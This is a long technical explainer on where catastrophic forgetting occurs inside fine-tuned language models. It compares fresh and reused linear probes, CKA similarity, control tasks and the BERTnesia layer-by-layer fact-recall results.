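# Forgetting in the upper layers of language models after sequential fine-tuning, as measured by probes

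## What are layers, probes and sequential fine-tuning, and what counts as forgetting?

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier material after a neural network trains on something new. For example, a language model that has learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative may do much worse at it after training on a question-answering dataset. Researchers want to know where in the model this loss happens. Language models consist of a stack of layers, and a common view is that the upper layers, those nearest the output, lose the earlier material first and lose the most of it. Researchers mainly check this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors to find out what information those vectors still carry.

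### Layers and the output head

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. Almost all current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017 in which every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. For layer number ℓ the step is

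h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for a token after layer ℓ.

After the last layer comes the output head, which turns the final hidden state into a prediction. In a model that predicts words, the head is a matrix that gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The final hidden state is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of each part of each layer. Because the head is linear, each word's score is also a sum, with one contribution from each of these vectors. Even the lowest layer therefore affects the output directly, as well as through the layers above it.

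The output head can only use information that is in the right form. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) applied the output heads of two 32-billion-parameter models directly to hidden states from lower layers and got almost nothing useful until close to the last layer. When they first trained a linear correction for each layer, the top-ranked word after layer 1 already matched the model's final prediction about 20% of the time, so some of the information was present by then in a form the head could not use directly.

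Work on forgetting uses two kinds of transformer. An encoder, such as Google's BERT, takes in the whole sentence at once and learns by filling in hidden words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of hiding "early" and "worm" in "The early bird catches the worm", so that the model has to recover both from all the remaining words. A decoder-only model, such as GPT, uses only the words to the left and learns to predict the next one, so after "The early bird catches the" it should give "worm" a high probability.

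Most comparisons of encoders and decoders make it hard to tell how much the difference matters, because the models also differ in size and training data. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Seq vs Seq* by training matched pairs that differed only in attention pattern and training objective. The pairs ranged from 17 million parameters (7 layers, hidden states of 256 numbers) to a billion (28 layers, 1,792 numbers). The encoders were better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders at generating text. Encoders are less fashionable now but still widely used, and the base version of BERT, an encoder, had 90 million downloads in March 2025. Most older studies of what individual layers contain also used encoders, so a finding about "the upper layers of language models" may be based on BERT and may not apply to a modern chat model.

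### From pretraining to a sequence of tasks

The word-prediction stage is called pretraining. It needs no human labels, because the words to be predicted are already in the text. It produces a general model that developers then adapt by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose. With an encoder, developers usually replace the word-predicting head with a new classifier on top of the final hidden states, then train on labelled examples. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a travel-site comment, "I love the food here. It's amazing!", labelled "positive". Training normally adjusts the classifier and all the layers below it. A developer can also freeze the layers, keeping their weights fixed, and train only the classifier, which prevents the layers from losing anything but also from adapting to the task.

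Sequential fine-tuning means doing this with one dataset after another, without going back to the earlier data. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) has a typical sequence of three:

- RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another
- WikiQA, where it decides whether a sentence answers a question
- Winogrande, where it picks which of two nouns fits a gap, a choice that takes some common sense.

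The experimenters measure accuracy on each task right after the model has trained on it, then test all three tasks again at the end. If accuracy on RTE is lower at the end, the two later rounds of training caused the drop. Winogrande can't show forgetting because no training follows it. The model can also forget what it learned in pretraining. After this sequence, it can be worse at recalling facts or judging grammar, which none of the three datasets were designed to teach.

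### Where the term comes from

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this kind of forgetting in 1989 and called it "catastrophic interference". *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their experiment with addition. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one word list after another also forget the first, but gradually. French traces the problem to the network's use of one shared set of weights to store everything, which is also what lets it generalise. Any adjustment to those weights for new material also affects what it stored before.

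Early evidence suggested that a network can give wrong answers without having lost the underlying knowledge. The first studies counted a pattern as forgotten if the network's output differed from the original by more than a set margin. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material. It often relearned very quickly, which would be strange if it had retained nothing. Later studies found cases where the old material really was lost.

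### Probes

Testing for forgetting by relearning changes the network being tested, but a probe leaves it unchanged. In the set-up described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), researchers run text through a model, collect the hidden states at one layer, and train a separate classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier does well on text it wasn't trained on, that layer's hidden states carry information about the property. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the model the information is available.

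A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information, a limit that Belinkov stresses. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave models that handle both images and text a picture and asked whether it contained a certain object. Probes on the hidden states recovered the colours and number of the other objects with near-perfect accuracy, though the question was not about them and the answer was a single word, yes or no. If hidden states hold this much information that never reaches the output, a model's answers are a poor guide to what fine-tuning has removed.

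### Three kinds of change

"Forgetting" can refer to a change in the answers or to a change in the hidden states, and the two can come apart.

Behavioural forgetting is a drop in the accuracy of the model's own outputs on an old task. Representation forgetting is a drop in how much information about that task a probe can recover from the hidden states, when researchers train a new probe on the fine-tuned model. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues define it as the accuracy of the best linear classifier on the old model's hidden states minus the accuracy of the best linear classifier on the new model's hidden states, both measured on the old task. Representational drift is any change in the hidden states, whether or not information is lost.

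A toy model illustrates the difference. Suppose its final hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The second is +1 if the review is about a restaurant and −1 if it is about a hotel. The test set contains all four combinations equally often, and the output head predicts "favourable" whenever the first number is above zero. The table shows four possible outcomes of training this model on a second task.

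| Effect of the second task | Reviews the model gets right | Fresh probe for favourable or not | Fresh probe for restaurant or hotel | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head now uses the second number; hidden states stay the same | 50% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Both numbers double | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| The two numbers swap places | 50% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| The second number becomes zero | 100% | 100% | 50% | yes |

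The first row shows only behavioural forgetting, which can happen when old and new tasks share one output head, as they do in a decoder-only model that gives all its answers in words. Doubling the numbers causes only drift. The swap is a small version of an example from Davari and colleagues, who point out that reordering the features can make the old head useless without any loss of knowledge. An old probe, trained before the second task and reused after it, would fail there for the same reason. Information is lost only in the last row, and accuracy on the reviews does not reveal the loss. Representation forgetting can therefore occur without behavioural forgetting, but not without drift, since a fresh probe on unchanged hidden states would recover the same information as before.

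Something close to the first row occurs in real training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, pretrained an eight-layer decoder-only model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped producing French well before step 100. Its internal representations of French held up until after that point, and in the meantime a little French training restored the language immediately. The representations also decayed with much longer fine-tuning. Behavioural forgetting came long before this, so testing only the outputs at step 100 would have wrongly suggested that the model had lost its French.

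Papers use the term "representational drift" in different ways. Luo and colleagues use it for the slow process that ends in the loss of the French representations. Lombardo and colleagues use it for the mismatch between the lower layers and the output head within a single model that has not been fine-tuned.

### The claim about the upper layers

Some direct evidence supports the idea that upper layers lose the most, though much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. Davari and colleagues trained a network on one set of image classes and then on another, and its accuracy on the first set fell from about 85% to 64%. They also trained fresh probes at six depths, before and after the second task. Probe accuracy rose by about one percentage point at the two lowest depths, fell by about a point or less at the next three, and fell by 5.7 points at the top. The largest loss was therefore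 near the output, but it was much smaller than the drop of more than 20 points in the network's own accuracy.

In earlier work on the same set-up, Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues compared hidden states before and after the second task using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.97 at the bottom of the network to 0.22 at the top, which they took as a sign of extreme forgetting in the upper layers. But a low similarity score is evidence of drift, and the toy model shows that drift can be large without any loss of information. Both groups found that the change was concentrated in the upper layers, but Ramasesh and colleagues inferred a much greater loss of knowledge.

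Researchers disagree even about where forgetting occurs in language models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026), which examines ten open-weight models, reports damage in the attention of the early layers and in the feed-forward parts of the middle and deep layers. It uses CKA and tracks weights, so it is better evidence about where models change than about where they lose information.

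The claim that forgetting happens in the upper layers can mean that their hidden states lose information, which fresh probes can test, or that changes to their weights cause the loss. The first can be true without the second, because every hidden state includes what the layers below have added. A change to the weights of layer 2 can therefore alter the hidden states of layer 12 even if the weights of layer 12 have not changed.

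## How is forgetting measured layer by layer?

An experimenter can test whether a layer has lost information by training fresh probes on that layer in two copies of the model, one from before the new training and one from after it. Small choices in how to make this comparison can hide forgetting or make it appear where there is none.

### The before-and-after procedure

The steps are:

1. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the model's weights, before fine-tuning and another after each task.
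2. Collect a probe set of texts with known labels for the old task or property, and set part of it aside for testing.
3. Run the same texts through each checkpoint with the weights frozen, and store the hidden states after every layer.
4. Train one probe for each layer of each checkpoint.
5. Score every probe on the held-out texts.
6. At each layer, subtract the later accuracy from the earlier one.

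A text of 20 tokens has 20 hidden states at every layer, so the experimenter also has to choose which of them to probe. For a property of one word, the natural choice is that word's hidden state. For a property of a whole text, the experimenter can average several hidden states. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged those of the last eight tokens of each prompt. The choice of hidden states and the settings for training the probes must be the same for both checkpoints, or the difference in accuracy may come from the probes rather than the model.

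Some studies of factual knowledge in BERT train a word-prediction decoder for each layer instead of a small classifier. Studies of longer task sequences repeat the procedure at every checkpoint.

In slightly simplified notation, the definition of representation forgetting that Davari and colleagues introduced in 2022 is

representation forgetting = T(W₁ f₁(X), Y) − T(W₂ f₂(X), Y)

where X and Y are the old task's inputs and labels, f₁(X) and f₂(X) are the hidden states of the earlier and later models, W₁ and W₂ are the best linear probes for each, and T is accuracy on held-out items. A negative result means that the later training made the old task easier to read.

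They also trained an image network on ten tasks in turn, each with ten classes of small photographs. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a fresh probe on the final network still reached 64.8%. The choice of measure also changed which training methods looked worthwhile. Replaying a few stored examples from earlier tasks during training kept accuracy on the first task at 61.3%, about 40 points above plain fine-tuning. Measured by fresh probes, the advantage was only 11 points (76.0% against 64.8%). These were small convolutional networks with no pretraining, so the result does not show which layers of a pretrained transformer forget most.

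### What old and fresh probes each test

A fresh probe tests whether a linear classifier can read the information at all, because it can adapt to whatever form the information now takes. Reusing an old probe tests whether the information is still there in the same form.

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes the score w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The score changes only when h moves along the direction of w. A probe trained before the hidden states drift can therefore lose its accuracy after a small drift along w, but a much larger drift at right angles to w doesn't affect it.

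To see what each of the two probes adds to the other, suppose an experimenter probes a 12-layer model at layers 6 and 12, before and after fine-tuning, with 1,000 test items.

| | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe before fine-tuning | 62% | 70% |
| Fresh probe after fine-tuning | 61% | 52% |
| Old probe after fine-tuning | 55% | 20% |
| Lost linear readability (before minus fresh) | 1 point | 18 points |
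| Changed code (fresh minus old) | 6 points | 32 points |

The old probe alone overstates how much information layer 12 lost. Its score drops by 50 points, of which 18 reflect lost linear readability. The other 32 arise because the information, though still present, is now encoded in a form the old probe cannot use.

The standard error of an accuracy near 50% on 1,000 items is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The one-point fall at layer 6 could therefore easily be chance, but the 18-point fall at layer 12 is too large for that. Because both probes answer the same items, a sharper test counts only the items that exactly one of them gets right. If the fresh probe at layer 6 misses 55 items that the earlier probe got right, and gets right 45 that the earlier probe missed, the net loss is 10 items with a standard error of about 10, which is still no evidence of forgetting. These standard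 errors reflect only the choice of test items, and repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed could change the figures further.

Old probes in real experiments sometimes fail as badly as the one at layer 12. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) continued training small language models and found that old probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. The information had survived, since a linear map plus a constant shift, fitted to pairs of old and new hidden states for the same inputs, restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotating the hidden states back recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the hidden states had changed by more than a rotation. Dingeto also tried a training objective that pulled hidden states towards reconstructions of themselves made from text. Fresh probes then lost accuracy too, even though the model predicted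 words as well as before. Old probes alone would not have distinguished these two cases.

Fine-tuning barely changes the performance of some other old probes. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones, then applied them unchanged to two fine-tuned successors of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Part of the rotation was probably in directions the probes don't use. In all eight cases, fresh probes trained on the successors did slightly better than the original probes had on the base models. For the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the old probe's AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.897, while a fresh probe reached 0.930. Differences this small are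 within the margin of error, but they show how an old probe can indicate a slight loss where a fresh one indicates a slight gain.

Researchers can also repair the old probe instead of replacing it. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear translation from an image network's new hidden states back to its old ones. Many features of the old states that had seemed deleted reappeared, although the translation tended to recover less as the number of later tasks grew. The translation is fitted without labels, which gives it an advantage over a fresh probe, since a fresh probe may partly relearn the old task from the labels it trains on.

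### Why a low CKA score does not show lost information

The CKA similarity score, short for centred kernel alignment, needs neither labels nor probes. The experimenter puts the hidden states from before fine-tuning into a table X, with one row per text and one column for each number in the hidden state, and those from after fine-tuning into a matching table Y. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give is

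CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when pairs of texts that had similar hidden states before still have similar ones after.

The appendix of Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, mistakenly squares both norms in the formula's denominator, and Davari and colleagues repeat the mistake. Comparing hidden states with themselves would then give a score of 1/‖XᵀX‖² instead of 1. The published scores range from near 1 downwards, so the error is presumably in the printed formula rather than the calculations. *RL's Razor* (2025), a more recent paper on forgetting, gives the norms correctly.

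Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotations of the hidden states and changes in their overall scale. It therefore gives a perfect score when two coordinates simply swap places, even though the swap can make a probe trained before fine-tuning fail. Rescaling some coordinates relative to others can lower the score, so a low score need not mean that information has been lost.

Suppose a hidden state consists of 100 unrelated numbers that all vary by the same amount, and fine-tuning multiplies one of them by ten. A linear probe can still read every number perfectly, but the CKA score between the hidden states before and after fine-tuning falls to 199 / (10 × 100.5), or about 0.20. If further training then sets the other 99 numbers to zero, almost all the information is gone, yet CKA across this second step is 0.995 because the one large number dominates the score.

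The same problem affects trained networks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports the opposite problem in a test on ten versions of BERT, where CKA was not very sensitive to deletions from the hidden states. The experimenters deleted more and more of the directions in which the hidden states varied least, and trained probes to classify film reviews from what remained. CKA's rank correlation with the loss of probe accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.86 and 0.87 for two rival measures.

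Davari and colleagues also compared their probe results with Ramasesh and colleagues' CKA scores for a second image network design. At the top of this network, CKA was 0.66, compared with 0.22 in the network described earlier, which suggests a much milder change. But probe accuracy at the top fell by 6.1 points, slightly more than in the first network. CKA also cannot show whether a change helped or hurt. At the bottom of the two networks, CKA was almost the same (0.97 and 0.95), but probe accuracy rose by 1.1 points in one and fell by 1.1 points in the other.

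CKA can still be useful for comparing fine-tuning runs. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Across runs with different settings, CKA ranked the models almost perfectly by how much accuracy they kept on an unrelated image task, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation was already 0.94 after the first pass through the training data, which makes CKA a good early warning for this model. But this was the model's own accuracy, not a probe's, and a measure can predict behavioural forgetting without showing whether the information has left the hidden states.

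### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained classifier, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model's representations encode. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking this with a control task. If the real task is to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random label from the same 45 and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be number 17. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

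In tests on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units identified parts of speech with almost the same accuracy, but the larger probe was much better at memorising.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
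| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The usual remedy is to keep the probe small, preferably linear. Penalising large weights also helped in some settings, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help reliably.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). This is probably because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe can memorise more there. Similarly, if fine-tuning made words harder to identify from a layer, probe accuracy would fall even if the layer still encoded grammar just as well. Running the control task before and after fine-tuning would reveal this.

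*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a probe's success on a control task may partly reflect information in the model, because the random labels depend only on the word and a hidden state carries information about which word it belongs to. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

Researchers have adapted the idea to other kinds of probe. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes geographical knowledge, shuffles the correct answers among the places ten times and averages the results as a control. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes might have succeeded just by detecting a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the experimenters shuffled labels only among hidden states from the same position. All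 50 main probes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B still beat this control.

A simpler check is to probe a network that never learned the material. Belinkov describes several studies in which probes did surprisingly well on networks with random weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of deliberately making a classifier forget one class, reports a related baseline from a model trained without any examples of that class. The model never predicted the class, but a new probe trained on its hidden states still recognised 45% of the examples. A score of 45% after attempted forgetting would therefore not show that any knowledge of the class had survived.

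Without such a baseline, "retention" percentages are hard to interpret. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained an image network on ten tasks in turn, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. Fresh probes at four depths, from bottom to top, kept 103%, 104%, 100% and 76% of their earlier accuracy. Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure of access at the output. But the 76% is just the top probe's later accuracy, 46.8%, divided by its earlier accuracy, 61.6%. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, and subtracting that from both accuracies reduces retention to 71%. If probes on an untrained network scored 40%, subtracting that instead would give 31%. At the lowest depth, the fresh probe reached 66.7%, well above the 54.8% the whole network achieved just after learning the task. Much of that score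 may come from general image features and the probe's own training.

### Overlap between training and test items

A probe can memorise answers especially easily when the same names appear in its training and test items. Suppose a probe is trained to name each city's country, and Marseille appears in ten sentences, eight for training and two for testing. The probe can learn to label hidden states resembling Marseille's as "France". After fine-tuning, a fresh probe can learn the same association from the same eight sentences, so its score may hardly change even if the model has lost all knowledge of where Marseille is.

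The remedy is to split the probe set by entity, so that the sentences about Marseille are either all in the training set or all in the test set. Tsatsos similarly held out a whole group of prompts for each test. The prompts paired safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which used probes to read the positions of objects from a robot-control model, split its data by complete episode. Frames from one episode can be nearly identical, so splitting frame by frame would put near-copies of the training items in the test set. Luo and colleagues tested some of their probes on grammar rules that were absent from the probes' training examples.

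Even with a careful split, a probe may rely on general features of the wording. To check for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone, without hidden states. Its AUC on the paired prompts was 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On prompts from another source, the text-only classifier reached 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84, so one model's probe beat it by only 0.03. Fine-tuning changes the model but not the text, so a probe that gets most of its score from obvious cues in the wording may keep that score after fine-tuning, which could be mistaken for retained knowledge.

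### Information that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can also miss information that is present. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each +1 or −1, and a review is favourable whenever the two have the same sign. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right, but a probe with one small hidden layer can. If fine-tuning moved a model from a simple code to one like this, a fresh linear probe would become less accurate even though every review could still be classified correctly from the hidden state. The 18-point drop in the invented example therefore shows a loss of linear readability, which is a weaker finding than a loss of information. Dingeto concluded that information was gone when fresh linear probes failed, but those failures also show only a loss of linear readability.

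A non-linear probe can detect information that a linear probe misses, but it is more likely to memorise the task. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from hidden states that still identify the input. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) mentions that larger probes also need more training data. Researchers disagree about how to handle probe complexity. Belinkov describes one group that recommends the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the total information, and another that measures how complex a probe has to be to reach a given accuracy. For a study of forgetting, it seems sensible to report both a linear probe and a small non-linear one, with control tasks for each. If only the linear probe gets worse, the information is probably still present but harder to extract.

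It is unclear how often information seems lost after sequential training only because the network now encodes it non-linearly. Filus and colleagues tried a non-linear translation between new and old hidden states and found that it did not significantly improve on the linear one. This suggests that non-linear encoding did not explain much of the apparent loss, at least in their image networks.

### Information that the model does not use

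Even an accurate and selective probe shows only that information is available. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where one property was the same in every example. The property was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the hidden states. Likewise, a fresh probe that succeeds after fine-tuning may be detecting information that no longer affects the model's answers.

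To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers alter the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions those probes relied on, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing a property that probes could read easily did not always do much damage. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, by contrast, improved a model's performance by using a probe for whether a verb's subject was singular or plural to adjust the hidden states. The model became better at choosing the right verb form in sentences designed to test this.

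Measuring forgetting this way requires running the same intervention on the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning. If removing a property lowered performance on the old task before fine-tuning but not afterwards, and a newly trained probe can still predict the property equally well, the model has probably stopped using information that it still encodes.

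## How much factual knowledge do the upper layers lose?

Early tests of BERT's factual knowledge used only its last layer. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) tested all 12 layers before and after fine-tuning. In an extended version (2021), they counted the individual facts that had disappeared and looked for the causes. Their results support the view that the upper layers lose the most knowledge. However, their main percentages describe the whole network, and part of the measured drop in knowledge at the last layer may not be a loss of facts.

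### Fill-in-the-blank questions at every layer

The questions come from LAMA, a test that Fabio Petroni and colleagues built in 2019 to find out whether language models could serve as stores of facts. Each question is a sentence with one word missing, as in BERT's pretraining, and the missing word is always a single token.

| Set | Questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,528 | Eyolf Kleven was born in ___. | Copenhagen |
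| T-REx | 34,017 | The capital of Germany is ___. | Berlin |
| ConceptNet | 12,514 | Rocks are ___. | solid |
| LAMA-SQuAD | 305 | Nathan Alterman was a ___. | poet |

Google-RE covers only places of birth, dates of birth and places of death. T-REx covers 41 kinds of relation, and ConceptNet tests common sense.

BERT's output head works only on the final hidden state, so Wallat and colleagues trained a separate word-prediction decoder for each layer. They froze BERT, masked 15% of the tokens in about two million tokens of Wikipedia text, and trained each decoder to predict the masked tokens from one layer's hidden states. A decoder turns the hidden state at a masked position into a new vector of 768 numbers, then gives each of about 30,000 words a probability. With about 24 million parameters, it is far larger than the probes that Hewitt and Liang recommend, though it never trains on the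 LAMA questions. Wallat and colleagues trained separate decoders for each fine-tuned model, so these count as fresh probes, even though they start from the weights of BERT's original head.

The score at each layer is P@1, the share of questions for which the correct word ranks first. For the network as a whole, the formula is

total P@1 = the maximum, over all layers ℓ, of P@1 at layer ℓ

The maximum seems to be taken separately for each question, so BERT counts as knowing a fact if any of the 12 decoders ranks the right word first. BERT's average score rises from layer to layer and reaches 29% on T-REx at the last one, so the published total of 34% is too high to be the score of the best single layer. Taking the maximum for each question also gives every question 12 chances of a lucky guess.

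### What fine-tuning removed

Wallat and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in six ways, starting from the same pretrained model each time, so each model's training sequence was only pretraining followed by one task. Two models learned to answer questions by marking the answer in a passage, one on the SQuAD 1 dataset and one on SQuAD 2, which adds 50,000 unanswerable questions. A third learned to rank passages by relevance to a query, using the MS MARCO dataset. Two more continued BERT's masked-word training, one on text from SQuAD and the other on text from MS MARCO. The last learned to label names in text.

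On T-REx, the scores of BERT and three of the fine-tuned models (ranking, SQuAD 2 and name labelling) are nearly the same up to layer 6 and then diverge. The ranking model stays closest to BERT, and the other two fall well behind. The similar scores in the lower layers are weak evidence that forgetting doesn't affect those layers. BERT's own score climbs steeply only after layer 8, so the decoders found fewer facts in the lower layers for fine-tuning to remove.

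The 2021 version compares the models fact by fact. A fact counts as forgotten if BERT answered it correctly at some layer and the fine-tuned model does so at none, and as acquired if the reverse is true. Both figures are relative to the number of facts BERT originally answered correctly, averaged over the four sets.

| Fine-tuning | Forgotten | Newly acquired |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, SQuAD 1 | 55% | 16% |
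| Question answering, SQuAD 2 | 53% | 19% |
| Masked words, MS MARCO | 42% | 31% |
| Passage ranking, MS MARCO | 35% | 17% |
| Masked words, SQuAD | 24% | 22% |

The average gives the 305 LAMA-SQuAD questions as much weight as the 34,017 in T-REx. Pooling all the questions would change the "forgotten" figures by about four points at most. The losses differ a lot between sets, though. Fine-tuning on SQuAD 1 question answering removed 68% of the Google-RE facts and 40% of the ConceptNet ones.

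The training objective matters, since fine-tuning on question answering removed more than twice as many facts as masked-word training on text from the same dataset. The effect of the text is harder to interpret. MS MARCO contains about 38% of the T-REx facts and SQuAD 11%, yet masked-word training removed more facts with MS MARCO than with SQuAD. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model has limited capacity and loses facts that rarely appear in the training text. MS MARCO has about 1.4 of the tested facts per thousand passages, compared with 34 in SQuAD. But the MS MARCO model also trained on far more text. It made three passes over 8.8 million passages, while the SQuAD model made four passes over roughly 500 articles, so the additional weight updates alone could have caused more forgetting.

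Some of the "acquired" facts cannot have come from the fine-tuning text. The SQuAD 1 question-answering model gained roughly 230 correct Google-RE answers, equal to 28% of the number BERT had known. But SQuAD documents mention both the person and the answer for only about 0.5% of the Google-RE facts (28 facts). Most of the other 200 or so are probably changed guesses, since a decoder can sometimes get a birthplace right by naming a large city. If so, some of the "forgotten" facts were lucky guesses too. Training the decoders again on an unchanged BERT, with different random seeds, would show how many facts seem to be acquired or forgotten by chance. Wallat and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

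### Four sets of facts in a row

To study the limits of BERT's memory, Wallat and colleagues also trained it on the LAMA facts, with the answers hidden. They kept the sets in a fixed order: Google-RE, T-REx, ConceptNet, LAMA-SQuAD. They trained one version on short sentences that state only the fact and another on the longer passages the facts came from. The table gives P@1 at the end of training and the loss on ordinary masked words, where a higher loss means worse predictions.

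| Training | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | LAMA-SQuAD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 10% | 29% | 15% | 13% | 2.1 |
| Short sentences, 1 pass | 11% | 44% | 36% | 36% | 2.9 |
| Short sentences, 2 passes | 12% | 48% | 53% | 75% | 3.5 |
| Short sentences, 10 passes | 96% | 87% | 88% | 99% | 5.4 |
| Passages, 1 pass | 10% | 34% | 39% | 43% | 3.2 |
| Passages, 10 passes | 17% | 36% | 86% | 99% | 6.0 |

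After one pass over the short sentences, the gains over BERT are 1, 15, 21 and 23 points, in the order of training. Wallat and colleagues conclude that BERT remembers the most recent facts best. That is plausible, but they never changed the order, and the last set is by far the smallest. They also tested only at the end, so the 11% on Google-RE could mean that BERT learned these facts and then lost them, or that one exposure was not enough to learn them. A test after each set would have distinguished the two.

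Wallat and colleagues also see signs of limited capacity, because learning more facts made BERT worse at ordinary word prediction, and its Google-RE score was still only 17% after ten epochs of training on the longer passages. But ten epochs on the short sentences taught BERT most of the 52,364 facts, so a lack of room for the facts themselves can't explain the low score with passages. The facts may be harder to learn from longer text. Word prediction may also have worsened because training that hides only the answers gives no practice at predicting other words. When Wallat and colleagues hid random words in the passages instead, the loss after ten epochs was lower (4.9), but P@1 on Google-RE and T-REx was slightly below BERT's original level.

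A "pass" appears to mean one trip through all four sets. In that case, the ten-pass runs returned to Google-RE nine times, so only the one-pass runs were truly sequential. The scores for the original BERT match its last-layer scores, so the experiment doesn't show which layers gained or lost facts.

### How much of the loss is in the upper layers?

Wallat and colleagues sometimes use "forgotten" for a difference between layers of one model. They write that the last layer of BERT, before any fine-tuning, has forgotten 18% of the T-REx facts and about a third of the others. For example, the decoder at layer 10 correctly completes "Rocky Balboa was born in ___" with "Philadelphia", while at the last layer "Philadelphia" ranks only 26th.

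The two meanings can give opposite results. In the 2020 version, the ranking model "forgets" 2% of the T-REx relation types in its last layer, compared with 7% for BERT, which makes it look better at remembering. These percentages count the relation types that were easier to read at an earlier layer than at the last. A probe on the ranking model's last layer still answers fewer T-REx questions than one on BERT's (23% against 29%). The 2021 version changes the table's label from "forgotten" to "best captured at an intermediary layer", which is more accurate.

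The 55% figure does compare before with after, but it counts facts that no layer can answer any more, so it does not isolate the upper layers. An appendix to the 2020 version gives better evidence, because it lists the last layer and the whole network separately. These are its T-REx scores:

| Model | Last layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29% | 34% |
| Passage ranking, MS MARCO | 23% | 29% |
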